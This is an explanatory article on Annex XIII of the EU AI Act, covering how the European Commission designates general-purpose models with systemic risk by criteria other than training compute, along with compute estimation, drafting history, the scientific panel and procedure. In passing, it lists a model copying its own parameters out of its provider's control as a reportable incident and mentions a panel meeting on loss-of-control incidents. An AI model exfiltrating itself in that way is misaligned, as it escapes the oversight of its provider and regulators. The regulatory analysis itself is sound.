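# Annex XIII of the EU AI Act: designating systemic-risk AI models by criteria other than compute

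## What is a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk?

A general-purpose AI model with systemic risk (a systemic-risk model) is a legal class in the Artificial Intelligence Act, the European Union's main law on AI. The class is for the most capable models on the EU market. Companies that supply these models must test them, manage their risks and report serious incidents, in addition to meeting the documentation duties that apply to every general-purpose model. Models ordinarily enter the class because of the amount of computing used to train them. The Act presumes that a model belongs in the class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic). The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can also designate a model individually. To do so, it must consider seven criteria in Annex XIII, which include the range of tasks the model performs,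 its level of autonomy, the tools it can use and its market reach.

### Models, systems and providers

The Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems. A model is the trained component, such as the neural network that produces a chatbot's text. It needs other parts, such as a user interface, to become a system that people can use. The European Commission applies the same distinction to AI agents, programs that take in information from their surroundings and act on it, in the FAQ on its AI Act Service Desk. An agent is typically a system that contains at least one general-purpose model.

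The duties for systemic-risk models fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. They apply whether or not the provider charges for the model, and wherever it has its offices. A company doesn't become a provider by buying access to someone else's model for its staff, but it can become one by retraining the model. The Commission's rule of thumb is that this happens when the retraining uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original.

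The distinction between model and system complicates one of Annex XIII's criteria for designation, the model's autonomy. The Act includes autonomy in its definition of an AI system but not in its definition of a general-purpose AI model, and much of what a model can do without human help depends on the software that others build around it.

### When a model counts as general-purpose

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be integrated into many different products. It excludes models used for research or prototyping before their release on the market. Because the definition sets no numerical threshold, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) provide an indicative test, which a model meets if its training compute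 exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (as text or speech) or turn text into images or video.

The figure is based on recital 98 of the Act, which treats models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data as general. Parameters are the numbers inside a network that training adjusts. The Commission estimated that eight models with between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters had each used between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP in training. The test gives special weight to language because the Commission thinks a model that generates it can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

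The test allows exceptions in both directions. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech generates text and exceeds the 10^23 FLOP threshold, but it is not general-purpose because it does only one task well. A model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP is general-purpose if it can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The Commission's other examples of models outside the class include ones for playing chess, forecasting weather and generating music, all at 10^24 FLOP. These exclusions also limit the Commission's power to designate models under Annex XIII, because Article 51, which creates that power, covers only general-purpose models. The Commission could not designate a chess model, however capable it was or however many people used it.

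### High-impact capabilities and systemic risk

Two further definitions separate systemic-risk models from other general-purpose models. The first, in Article 3(64), is of high-impact capabilities, which a model has if it is at least as capable as the best general-purpose models have proved to be. The European Commission rejects a fixed level and expects the standard to change as capabilities grow, so performance that put a model among the most advanced two years ago may not do so now.

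Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities that has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact may come from the model's reach or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, which includes the many firms and products that build on the model. A flaw in one company's customer-service bot would not meet this definition, but the same flaw in a model used by several thousand such bots might, if that model were also among the most capable.

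### The two routes in Article 51

Under Article 51(1)(a), a general-purpose AI model is classified as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, which must be assessed with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks. Under Article 51(1)(b), it is also classified this way if the Commission decides, considering the criteria in Annex XIII, that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those in point (a). The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a warning, called a qualified alert, from the scientific panel of independent experts that advises it.

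The first route needs no Commission decision. Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities once its cumulative training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing this threshold, or of learning earlier that it will, which may be before training begins. The duties apply as soon as the model meets the condition. A provider may try to rebut the presumption, for example with benchmark results showing that its model is behind the most advanced ones. Safety measures do not help rebut it, because the Commission holds that a model with good safeguards still poses the risk those safeguards are meant to control.

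Read literally, point (a) also covers a model below the compute threshold if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. In practice, classification under point (a) depends almost entirely on compute. The guidelines leave the choice of tools and benchmarks to future delegated acts, which are European Commission measures that amend or supplement specified parts of a law unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. The Commission states in its FAQ that it does not expect providers of models below 10^25 FLOP to notify it or meet the safety and security duties unless it has designated their model, so designation is effectively the only way these duties come to apply to such a model.

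That route is narrower than it looks, because a model with modest training compute has to match a frontier that other developers keep advancing, often with far more compute. Better training methods can close some of the gap, but leading developers can use them too. When a model's test scores fall short, the words "or an impact" seem to let the Commission rely instead on the model's effect on the market or society.

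### How to estimate training compute

The Commission concedes in the guidelines that training compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". Compute is useful because it combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number, which a provider can work out in advance.

There are two common methods for estimating training compute. The first multiplies the number of chips by the time they run, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they reach in practice. One of the Commission's examples uses Nvidia H100 chips running at half their peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. On those assumptions, 10^25 FLOP takes about 5.6 million chip-hours, or a little over three weeks on 10,000 chips.

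The second method starts from the design of the model. For large "dense" language models, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token (a word or piece of a word), the guidelines give this approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, are needed when the network makes its prediction, and about four more when the training procedure works backwards through the network to correct the parameters.

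The guidelines' formula is for dense models and uses the total number of parameters as P. Many large models are not dense. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters, the "active" ones, to process each token. The general rule behind the formula is to multiply the number of training passes by the operations in each pass. Inactive parameters add almost no operations, so P should be the number of active parameters for a mixture-of-experts model.

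Take a model with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is a third of the threshold, so the error of up to 30 percent that the Commission accepts in estimates would not change the answer. The choice of parameter count would change it. If the same model had 600 billion parameters in total and its provider used that number in the formula, the result would be about 5.3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than five times the threshold.

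The estimate so far covers only the first large training run. The threshold applies to cumulative compute, so the provider must add the compute used for later fine-tuning and the compute used to generate synthetic training data, including discarded samples, unless that data is publicly accessible. The Commission treats all versions that one provider develops from the same initial run as a single model, so later training adds to the same total. In the example, the provider could use about twice as much compute again before the model crossed the threshold.

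When counting a model's compute, providers may leave out safety testing, exploratory experiments that produce only knowledge, and the training of a "parent" model used for distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. The last exclusion matters most for Annex XIII because a distilled model can acquire much of its parent's ability while its own compute stays far below 10^25 FLOP.

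### What the status costs a provider

Every provider of a general-purpose model has duties under Article 53. It must keep technical documentation, give information to firms that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of its training data. Article 55 adds four duties for systemic-risk models:

- evaluate the model with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
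- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level;
- track, document and report serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model providers;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack, theft and leaks.

The work continues as long as the model is on the market. According to the Commission, reportable incidents include a serious security breach and a model copying its own parameters out of the provider's control.

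Providers of free and open-source models are normally exempt from the documentation duties and, if they are based outside the EU, from appointing a representative there. They lose these exemptions when their model is classified as having systemic risk. Designation can therefore require more changes from an open-source developer than from a company that already kept full documentation.

Providers can show compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drew up, or by justifying measures of their own. Following the Code does not create a legal presumption of conformity. Only formal technical standards would do that, and the Commission had not yet requested any for models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that its research service updated in October 2026.

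### Dates, and what the 2026 amendments left alone

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The duties for model providers have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to designate models since then. *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026) lists the enforcement powers the Commission gained on 2 August 2026: it can demand information, obtain access to models for evaluation, order corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The lawyer Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal information requests to model providers on 24 August 2026.

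A provider that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to bring it into compliance. The Commission counts all of a provider's versions from one initial training run as the same model, so this grace period can also cover a later version released under a new name.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July 2026, amended the Act with effect from 27 July. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but left Articles 51 to 55 and the definitions of models and systemic risk unchanged. The Commission kept its power to change the compute threshold by delegated act. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which shows the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, still gives the threshold as 10^25 FLOP and marks no amendment. No delegated act changing the figure is known to have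 been adopted since.

In 2025 the regulatory news service MLex reported that the Commission planned to update the 10^25 FLOP threshold, and that France and Germany wanted it raised to reduce the burden on their own companies. A higher threshold would release some models from the presumption, and the Commission would then have to designate any of them it wanted to bring back. A review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, however, the journalist Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the following months.

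## What are the Annex XIII criteria, and what must the Commission find?

To designate a model, the Commission must find that it has "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to those in Article 51(1)(a), the provision on high-impact capabilities. Annex XIII lists seven criteria that the Commission must consider. Only one includes a number, 10,000 business users, and none has a fixed weight. It is also unsettled whether a model with a great many users but unremarkable abilities can qualify. Much of that uncertainty dates from a few days in late 2023, when negotiators deleted a rule that would have covered such a model but kept some of the wording that referred to the rule.

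### The seven criteria

The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the Annex in *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. In paraphrase, the criteria are:

- (a) the number of parameters;
- (b) the quality or size of the data set, measured for example in tokens;
- (c) the compute used in training, in FLOP or as indicated by a combination of other variables, such as estimated cost, time or energy use;
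- (d) the kinds of input and output the model handles, the state-of-the-art thresholds for high-impact capabilities in each kind, and specific types of input and output, such as biological sequences;
- (e) benchmarks and evaluations of the model's capabilities, including the number of tasks it can do without additional training, its adaptability to new tasks, its level of autonomy and scalability, and the tools it has access to;
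- (f) whether the model has a high impact on the EU's internal market because of its reach, with a presumption that it does once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU;
- (g) the number of registered end-users.

Points (a) to (c) describe what went into the model. Compute is one of them and has no threshold, so the Commission has to consider it even for a model trained with well under 10^25 FLOP. Compute depends mainly on the other two, parameters and data, so a model trained with little compute will usually also have relatively few parameters or relatively little data. The case for designating such a model then has to rest mostly on points (d) to (g).

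Data quality is a partial exception, because good data can produce a strong model with modest compute. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an early analysis of the political deal on the Act, noted that smaller models with more and better data could already outperform larger ones. But a token count measures only the size of a dataset, and the Annex gives no measure of quality. The Annex also doesn't specify whether point (a) counts all of a mixture-of-experts model's parameters or only the active ones.

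The substitutes for FLOP in point (c) are useful when a company hasn't disclosed its compute, but they are rough. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent and draws 700 watts, the 5.6 million chip-hours in the Commission's example come to about $11 million and 3.9 gigawatt-hours, excluding cooling. A developer paying half as much per hour could buy twice the compute with the same budget, which is a good reason to combine several variables.

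Point (d) refers to thresholds for each kind of input and output, which suggests that the Commission should compare an image generator with the best image generators, not the best chatbots. The Annex doesn't supply these thresholds. The only special type of data it names is biological sequences, the strings of letters that represent DNA, RNA or proteins. A model that can read and write them could help design a drug or a pathogen. But a model that handled only protein sequences would probably not be general-purpose, so the wording matters mainly for general models that also work with biological data.

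Autonomy appears only in point (e), where it is one of five aspects of a single criterion, the benchmarks and evaluations of the model's capabilities. The other four are the number of tasks, adaptability, scalability and access to tools. A high level of autonomy would therefore strengthen a finding about capabilities, but it isn't a separate ground for designation. Recital 111, part of the Act's preamble, lists autonomy and access to tools as examples of the criteria, alongside the data set and the number of users, and doesn't mention benchmarks. The Commission must consider autonomy under either wording, but point (e) implies that it should look for test results.

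The Annex doesn't define the level of autonomy or scalability, or explain how to count tasks. Scalability could mean that the model performs better when users use more compute on a task, or that users can run many copies of it at once.

Under point (f), the Commission may presume that a model has a high impact on the internal market once it is available to 10,000 business users. The Commission may not presume systemic risk on that basis, and it must still consider the other six criteria. Point (g) sets no threshold for the number of end-users and, unlike point (f), doesn't require them to be in the EU. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) gives a figure of 1,000,000 end-users, but this does not appear in the Annex.

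### How the criteria bind the Commission

The Annex's opening sentence says that the Commission "shall take into account" the listed criteria, so it must consider every one, though it may give one of them very little weight. If a provider kept its parameter count secret, for example, a decision that estimated the number would be legally safer than one that ignored it.

Annex XIII sets no weights and no minimum score. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, the Commission should decide "on the basis of an overall assessment of the criteria". Carey objects that the Act doesn't make clear whether the list is exhaustive or selective and, if selective, how to weigh one item against another. The complaint about weights is fair. The word "shall" partly answers the other complaint because it requires the Commission to consider every item, but the Commission may be able to consider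 other things too. For example, the list doesn't include whether people can download the model, although a provider can't withdraw a model that thousands of people have already copied. Article 52(4) allows designation "on the basis of criteria set out in Annex XIII", which suggests that facts outside the list could support a decision but not justify one on their own.

One possible way to combine the criteria comes from the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* describes a study of disinformation and the war in Ukraine that the Commission published in 2023. In that study, the more dangerous the content was, the smaller the audience needed for a systemic risk. Applied to AI models, a very capable model would need few users to qualify, while a very widely used one could qualify with somewhat weaker capabilities. The method doesn't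 transfer directly, because posts on a platform are public and most of what a model produces is not, but it is at least compatible with an overall assessment.

The Commission can also change the list by adopting delegated acts "specifying and updating the criteria", according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. It could define the level of autonomy, change the figure of 10,000 or set a number for point (g). It is less clear whether it could add an eighth criterion or delete one, since neither is obviously specifying or updating. This power is optional, whereas Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the compute threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art.

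Delegated acts may change only the non-essential elements of a law, as Carey explains. The equivalence test is in Article 51(1)(b), outside the Annex, so if that test requires advanced capabilities, the Commission couldn't remove the requirement by using a delegated act to rewrite the Annex's criteria.

### Where the wording came from

The European Parliament, the Council (which represents the member states' governments) and the Commission settled the rules for general-purpose models in the last weeks of 2023. Regulating models by their scale was already under discussion. In October, Google's *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023) urged negotiators to reject a proposed tier for "general purpose systems at scale". In November, according to IAPP's *AI Act co-rapporteurs to pitch 'high-impact' criteria*, Parliament's lead negotiators,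 Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei, drafted four preliminary criteria for "high-impact" models, with firm thresholds.

Technology's Legal Edge's *EU AI Act update* (2023) reports that France, Germany and Italy jointly proposed self-regulation through codes of conduct instead of binding rules for such models, and that the Commission circulated a compromise on 19 November. Agence Europe's *Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise on foundation models* reports that the three countries still didn't support the approach of Spain, which then held the Council presidency, when ambassadors prepared to discuss it on 1 December.

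The Presidency's text of 28 November, in the Council of the European Union's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023), had three routes into the systemic-risk class. A model could have high-impact capabilities, it could have "a significant impact on the internal market due to its reach", or the AI Office could decide that its capabilities or impact were equivalent to those in the first two routes. The text presumed a significant impact if a model had 10,000 registered business users in the EU, so such a model was in the class unless its provider could show that, exceptionally, it posed no systemic risk. The annex for designations listed only parameters or data, the cost of training, and performance benchmarks, with nothing on autonomy, tools or users.

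The Presidency's cover note gives no reason for the 10,000 figure. The figure probably came from the Digital Markets Act, the EU's 2022 law on dominant online platforms. That law presumes that a platform is an important gateway between businesses and consumers if it has at least 45 million monthly end-users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* notes that the deal on AI models drew on this law and includes a similar process for rebutting a presumption.

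Eight days later, the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), dated 6 December, dropped the separate route for reach and made the figure of 10,000 a criterion for designation in the annex. That item has a stray "4" in front of it and an unclosed bracket, so someone seems to have pasted it in from another list. The annex is also longer, and its item on benchmarks now includes the number of tasks, adaptability, "degree of autonomy and scalability" and tools.

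The autonomy wording thus entered the annex between these two texts. It is uncertain who proposed it. According to a note at the top of the December text, bold type marks changes from a Commission proposal, so the Commission may have written it. A draft recital in the same document also lists autonomy and tools among the influences on systemic risk, along with release strategies and the potential to remove guardrails, but the last two did not become criteria. The next day, Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) relayed a press report that the new annex was for "qualitative designation decisions".

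The negotiators did not adjust the equivalence test to match. Point (b) was now the designation power, but the AI Office still had to find capabilities or impact equivalent to "points a) and b)". Read literally, this wording let the office designate a model for being equivalent to one it had already designated. The mistake was still in the annex of the agreed text of January 2024, which is in the Council of the European Union's *Analysis of the final compromise text with a view to agreement* (2024). The published Act refers only to point (a). The lawyer-linguists who check EU legislation may have made the correction, since they still had to revise the January text. The words "or an impact" remained, although the provision they referred to had been removed.

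| | 28 November 2023 | 6 December 2023 | 26 January 2024 | Published Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold (FLOP) | 10^26 | 10^25 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| Separate route for reach | Yes | No | No | No |
| Annex compares the model with | Points (a) and (b) | Points (a) and (b) | Points (a) and (b) | Point (a) |
| Autonomy in the annex | No | "Degree of autonomy" | "Degree of autonomy" | "Level of autonomy" |
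| 10,000 business users in the annex | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Commission updates the criteria by | Implementing act | Delegated act | Delegated act | Delegated act |

The change in the last row affected who could check the Commission. The Presidency preferred implementing acts because they involve the member states more closely, but by January it had accepted that only delegated acts were legally possible.

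### Can reach alone be enough?

Suppose a model has 50,000 registered business users in the EU but scores far below the best models on every benchmark. The draft of 28 November would normally have classified it as a systemic-risk model. Under the Act as published, there are reasonable arguments both for and against designating it.

The argument against designating a model for its reach alone starts from Article 51(1)(a), which covers only high-impact capabilities. If a designated model must be equivalent to that, it has to be near the frontier. Article 3(65) supports this reading because it defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, and a risk that came only from a model's popularity would not fit. Negotiators also removed a draft rule based on reach alone. The Council of the European Union then told ambassadors in January 2024 that classification, including by designation,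 would initially "depend on the capability". On this reading, a large user base shows how far a risk could spread but can't substitute for advanced capabilities.

The argument for designation relies on the words "or an impact", which would add almost nothing if a model also needed near-frontier capabilities to be designated. Under the more explicit wording of Recital 111, a model presents systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". Two of the seven criteria measure only reach. The Digital Services Act also provides an EU precedent, because it uses the number of users to determine which platforms have the heaviest duties.

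The drafts also weaken the argument from Article 3(65). The text of 28 November already defined systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities but also allowed designation based on reach, so its drafters evidently thought the two were compatible. The definition later became more favourable to reach. The 6 December text required both a significant market impact due to reach and actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, rights or society, whereas the published Act allows the impact to come from either.

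Recital 111 is the best evidence for the reach reading, but it has weaknesses. The EU's Court of Justice has held that recitals have no binding force and can't justify departing from a law's articles, although they can help interpret unclear ones. The recital's phrase about reach also matches the deleted route of 28 November almost word for word, so it may be another leftover. And the same sentence starts from the premise that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities".

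The capability reading therefore seems somewhat stronger, because it rests on the articles and gives the definition of systemic risk its ordinary meaning. But it doesn't explain "or an impact" well, and a court could adopt the other reading. A designation based on user numbers alone would be legally risky. The Commission would have a stronger case for designating a popular model that was also close to the frontier, because its reach could make up for a small shortfall in capability.

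### Must the Commission also prove systemic risk?

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, propose a stricter test, under which a model must both have high-impact capabilities and exhibit systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it. Otherwise, they argue, any of the most advanced models would count as systemically risky, even if near-perfect guardrails prevented it from causing harm.

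Article 52 gives them some support. A provider whose model has high-impact capabilities may still argue that, exceptionally, it presents no systemic risks, which would make little sense if high-impact capabilities and systemic risks were the same thing. Article 52(4) also refers to the Commission designating a model "as presenting systemic risks". But Article 51(1) classifies a model that meets "any of the following conditions", and neither condition mentions a separate proof of risk. The example of guardrails also conflicts with the Commission's guidelines, under which safeguards are not a reason to exclude a model from the class.

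The disagreement matters most for designation. The Act presumes systemic risk only above the compute threshold, where the provider has to make the case that there is none. If Hacker and colleagues are right, the Commission would have to identify a particular risk and show how it could spread, and high benchmark scores would not be enough. A cautious Commission would probably do this anyway, to protect its decision in court.

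How hard that would be depends on what makes a risk "specific" to high-impact capabilities. Hacker and colleagues consider three meanings. If a whole category of risk had to be unique to the most advanced models, very little would qualify, because older models can also help with cyberattacks or disinformation. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* also found that most of the risks in OpenAI's own safety report on GPT-4, its leading model in 2023, had already appeared in smaller predecessors. If a risk could count even when other models shared it, even false statements and large-scale discrimination could qualify. Hacker and colleagues would like a more open rule like this, but they conclude that the law supports a middle position, in which the risk must be significantly higher in the most advanced models than in less advanced ones.

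Under that middle position, a model could qualify if it gave an attacker much more help with a biological weapon than older models do, but a popular model with the same biases as its predecessors could not, however many people those biases affected. Hacker and colleagues consider this a mistake in the Act. They argue that models can cause systemic harm without being advanced, and cite older image models that people have used to make fake nude pictures of others. They want legislators to define systemic risk without reference to the frontier and then decide separately which providers should have the extra duties.

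They also question what an impact on the "Union market" means. If it covered only commercial effects, damage to elections or equal treatment might not count unless it also disrupted business. They prefer a broader meaning that includes fundamental rights, partly because protecting those rights is one of the Act's stated aims. Under that meaning, the Commission could cite harm to people, as well as the number of firms that depend on a model, when designating it based on impact.

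The Commission would also need to know which models to compare against. Article 51 refers to point (a), and so to the most advanced models at the time. Recital 111 refers instead to the capabilities or impact "captured by the set threshold", which means models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. These two groups were much closer together in 2023. Since then the frontier has advanced but the threshold has not changed, so a model can now exceed 10^25 FLOP and still be far behind the best. An efficient smaller model might match the weakest models above the threshold without coming near the frontier. That would support designating it under the recital but not under Article 51, which is the binding text.

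## How does a designation proceed, and how can a provider contest it?

The Commission can start a designation on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. It then gathers evidence, lets the provider respond and adopts a decision. The extra duties apply from the moment the provider learns of the decision. General EU law governs much of this process, because the Act sets no deadline for the Commission and no detailed procedure for designations. The procedural rules the Commission adopted in July 2026 cover model evaluations and fines, not designations. A provider that objects can go to the EU courts at once, or wait six months and ask the Commission to reassess, but reassessment doesn't correct mistakes in the original decision.

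### Who sits on the scientific panel

The Commission invited applications to the scientific panel in June 2025 and announced its 60 members on 1 June 2026, according to *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), an overview by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. Nobody could therefore send an alert during the first ten months of the designation power.

Most members are academics, and the others work in public-sector bodies, independent research or civil society. The European Commission lists the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as a member and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as the members' nominee for chair. It also records a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which people lost control of models and about recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI.

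The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the panel's working rules. Members serve renewable two-year terms. At least four-fifths must be nationals of an EU country or of Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, with no more than three from any one of those countries. During their term they can't work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and the panel's secretariat publishes their declarations of interest. The AI Office and the Commission's research centre run the secretariat jointly, so the panel depends on the Commission, which it advises, for its administration.

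### How the panel adopts an alert

Panel members can begin preparing an alert whenever they choose. If at least three of them ask, the chair can have the secretariat organise hearings to collect evidence from outsiders. Under the European Commission's *Article 90* text, the alert must identify a point of contact at the provider, describe the facts, give the panel's reasons and include anything else the panel considers relevant. Issuing it takes a simple majority of all 60 members, or 31 votes.

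Once the alert is complete, the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to request information, evaluate the model or demand corrective measures. If it chooses none of these, it closes the alert. The office can also ask for more information before the two weeks start. The 2025 regulation doesn't mention designation as a possible response to an alert, so an alert sets no deadline for the Commission to decide whether to designate the model.

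The pay rules may slightly discourage alerts. Members receive a fee for tasks the AI Office has requested, which seems to exclude alerts they write on their own initiative.

### Which kind of alert can lead to designation?

Under Article 90(1), the panel can issue an alert if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model (a) poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or (b) meets the conditions in Article 51. Article 52(4), in the official text from the European Commission, refers only to alerts under point (a), although point (b) seems the more natural starting point because Article 51 contains the test for designation.

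This could be a drafting mistake, as Article 51(1)(b) mentions a qualified alert without choosing between the grounds. But the reference can also make sense as written. A model meets one of the two conditions in Article 51 only once the Commission has designated it, so the panel can't suspect an undesignated model of meeting that condition. The panel can suspect that the model meets the other condition, which is having high-impact capabilities. In practice, this mostly means that the model is above the compute threshold and its provider hasn't notified the Commission. On this reading, point (b) covers unnotified models and point (a) covers possible designations.

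The answer matters little, because the Commission can always designate on its own initiative, using what it learned from any alert. The panel could also cite both grounds in one alert to avoid an argument. If it relied on point (a) alone, it would have to identify the harm it expected, since high benchmark scores or a large number of users would not be enough.

### How the Commission gathers evidence

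Several Annex XIII criteria depend on facts that only the provider may know, such as the number of parameters or registered users. The Commission's powers to obtain these facts are an awkward fit for the purpose. Under *Article 91*, it can request the documents that a provider has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, and any other information it needs to assess the provider's compliance with the Act. A provider whose model is not yet classified as systemic-risk has no Article 55 documents, and if the model is open-source, the provider may also lack most of the Article 53 documents. Designation also isn't obviously a question of compliance, since the provider may have broken no rule.

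Model evaluations raise the same difficulty. The European Commission's *Article 92* text lets the AI Office evaluate a model to assess compliance when the information it has gathered is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. The second ground covers only "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", and a candidate for designation is not yet one.

A qualified alert helps with both problems. After such an alert, Article 90(2) allows the Commission to use its investigative powers "for the purpose of assessing the matter", which can include whether the model belongs in the class. A provider could reply that Article 90(2) doesn't remove the conditions in Articles 91 and 92, but the Commission's reading would probably prevail, because otherwise Article 90(2) would add very little to its powers. The Commission doesn't need an alert to designate a model, but an alert gives it a firmer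 legal basis for demanding evidence.

The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider. One member, acting as rapporteur for a task, makes the request with the support of at least a third of the panel, or 20 members. The AI Office can refuse if it considers the request unnecessary or disproportionate. If it accepts the request, only the rapporteur and the contributors to that task see the provider's answers.

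The AI Office may not always need its formal powers. The law firm Wilson Sonsini reports that the office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" and turns to its formal powers if these don't resolve its concerns. The office can also run benchmarks on any model that the public can download or buy access to, but it can't get the training data, the compute total or the customer list that way.

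### What the 2026 procedural rules cover

The Commission published draft rules for proceedings against model providers in March 2026 and took comments until 9 April, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). It adopted the final version, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), on 20 July. The rules entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

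When the Commission evaluates a model, it can ask for access to the source code, the weights (the model's parameters) and the infrastructure that hosts it, and for at least the same access as the provider's own employees have. It can also require the provider to turn off logging of the evaluators' activity. It may appoint members of the scientific panel as evaluators without a further selection procedure, and the provider can object if it doubts an evaluator's independence.

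The rules set out a full defence procedure for fines. The provider receives preliminary findings and has at least 21 days to answer them in no more than 50 pages, excluding annexes. The draft allowed as few as 14 days, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. The provider can see the documents mentioned in the findings, while its outside lawyers and experts can see nearly the whole file under confidentiality terms.

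Article 1 limits the regulation to evaluations and fines, so a provider facing designation can't rely on the 21 days or the rules on access to the file. If the Commission evaluates the model before deciding whether to designate it, the rules apply only to the evaluation.

### The hearing, the decision and the public list

A provider has the right to respond before the European Commission designates its model. In its guidelines, the Commission commits to sending a draft decision and giving access to the file before it rejects a provider's rebuttal of the compute presumption. It makes no similar commitment for designations. But its commitment on rebuttals is based on Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which covers any individual measure that would adversely affect someone, as designation clearly would.

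Article 94 of the Act, as reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* page, gives model providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on market surveillance. Article 18 requires authorities to state their reasons, explain how to appeal and, except in urgent cases, allow at least ten working days for a response. The wording of Article 94 does not limit it to enforcement, although it appears in the Act's chapter on enforcement rather than with the rules on designation.

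There is no transition period after the decision, so a provider that waits for the outcome before starting work on risk assessment and incident reporting will already be late.

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to ensure that a list of systemic-risk models is published and kept up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets and other confidential information. The list must cover every systemic-risk model, including those that qualify because of their compute. The Act doesn't specify what each entry should contain or when the first list is due. A model's status doesn't depend on being listed, so a provider can't use its model's absence from the list as a defence.

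### Designation, failure to notify and rebuttal

Article 52 covers three situations that look alike but differ in who has to prove what.

| | Designation under Annex XIII (Article 52(4)) | Model the provider failed to notify (Article 52(1)) | Rebuttal of the presumption (Article 52(2)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical model | Below 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^25 FLOP |
| Who must prove what | The Commission: capabilities or impact equivalent to high-impact capabilities | The Commission: the model meets Article 51(1)(a), normally by showing its compute | The provider: the model presents no systemic risk, usually because it lacks high-impact capabilities |
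| When the duties start | When the provider learns of the decision | When the model met the condition | When the model met the condition |
| Fine for failing to notify | No | Possible | No, if the provider notified in time |
| Reassessment under Article 52(5) | Yes | No | No |

The Act doesn't expressly allocate the burden of proof for designations under Annex XIII. The Commission bears it because it is imposing new duties and has no general presumption to rely on. The one exception is the presumption of market impact at 10,000 business users, and a provider would need its own evidence to dispute that.

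An unnotified model is easier for the Commission to designate, because the model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities once the Commission shows that training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission treats the provider's duties as starting when the model met this condition, so the provider may already have been in breach for months when the decision arrives.

To rebut the presumption, a provider must submit its arguments with its notification, and those arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission advises providers to submit benchmark results, or forecast results if training isn't finished, and details such as the number of parameters, the training techniques and the tools they expect the model to use. It also considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold, so a rebuttal is harder at 10^26 FLOP than at 1.1 × 10^25.

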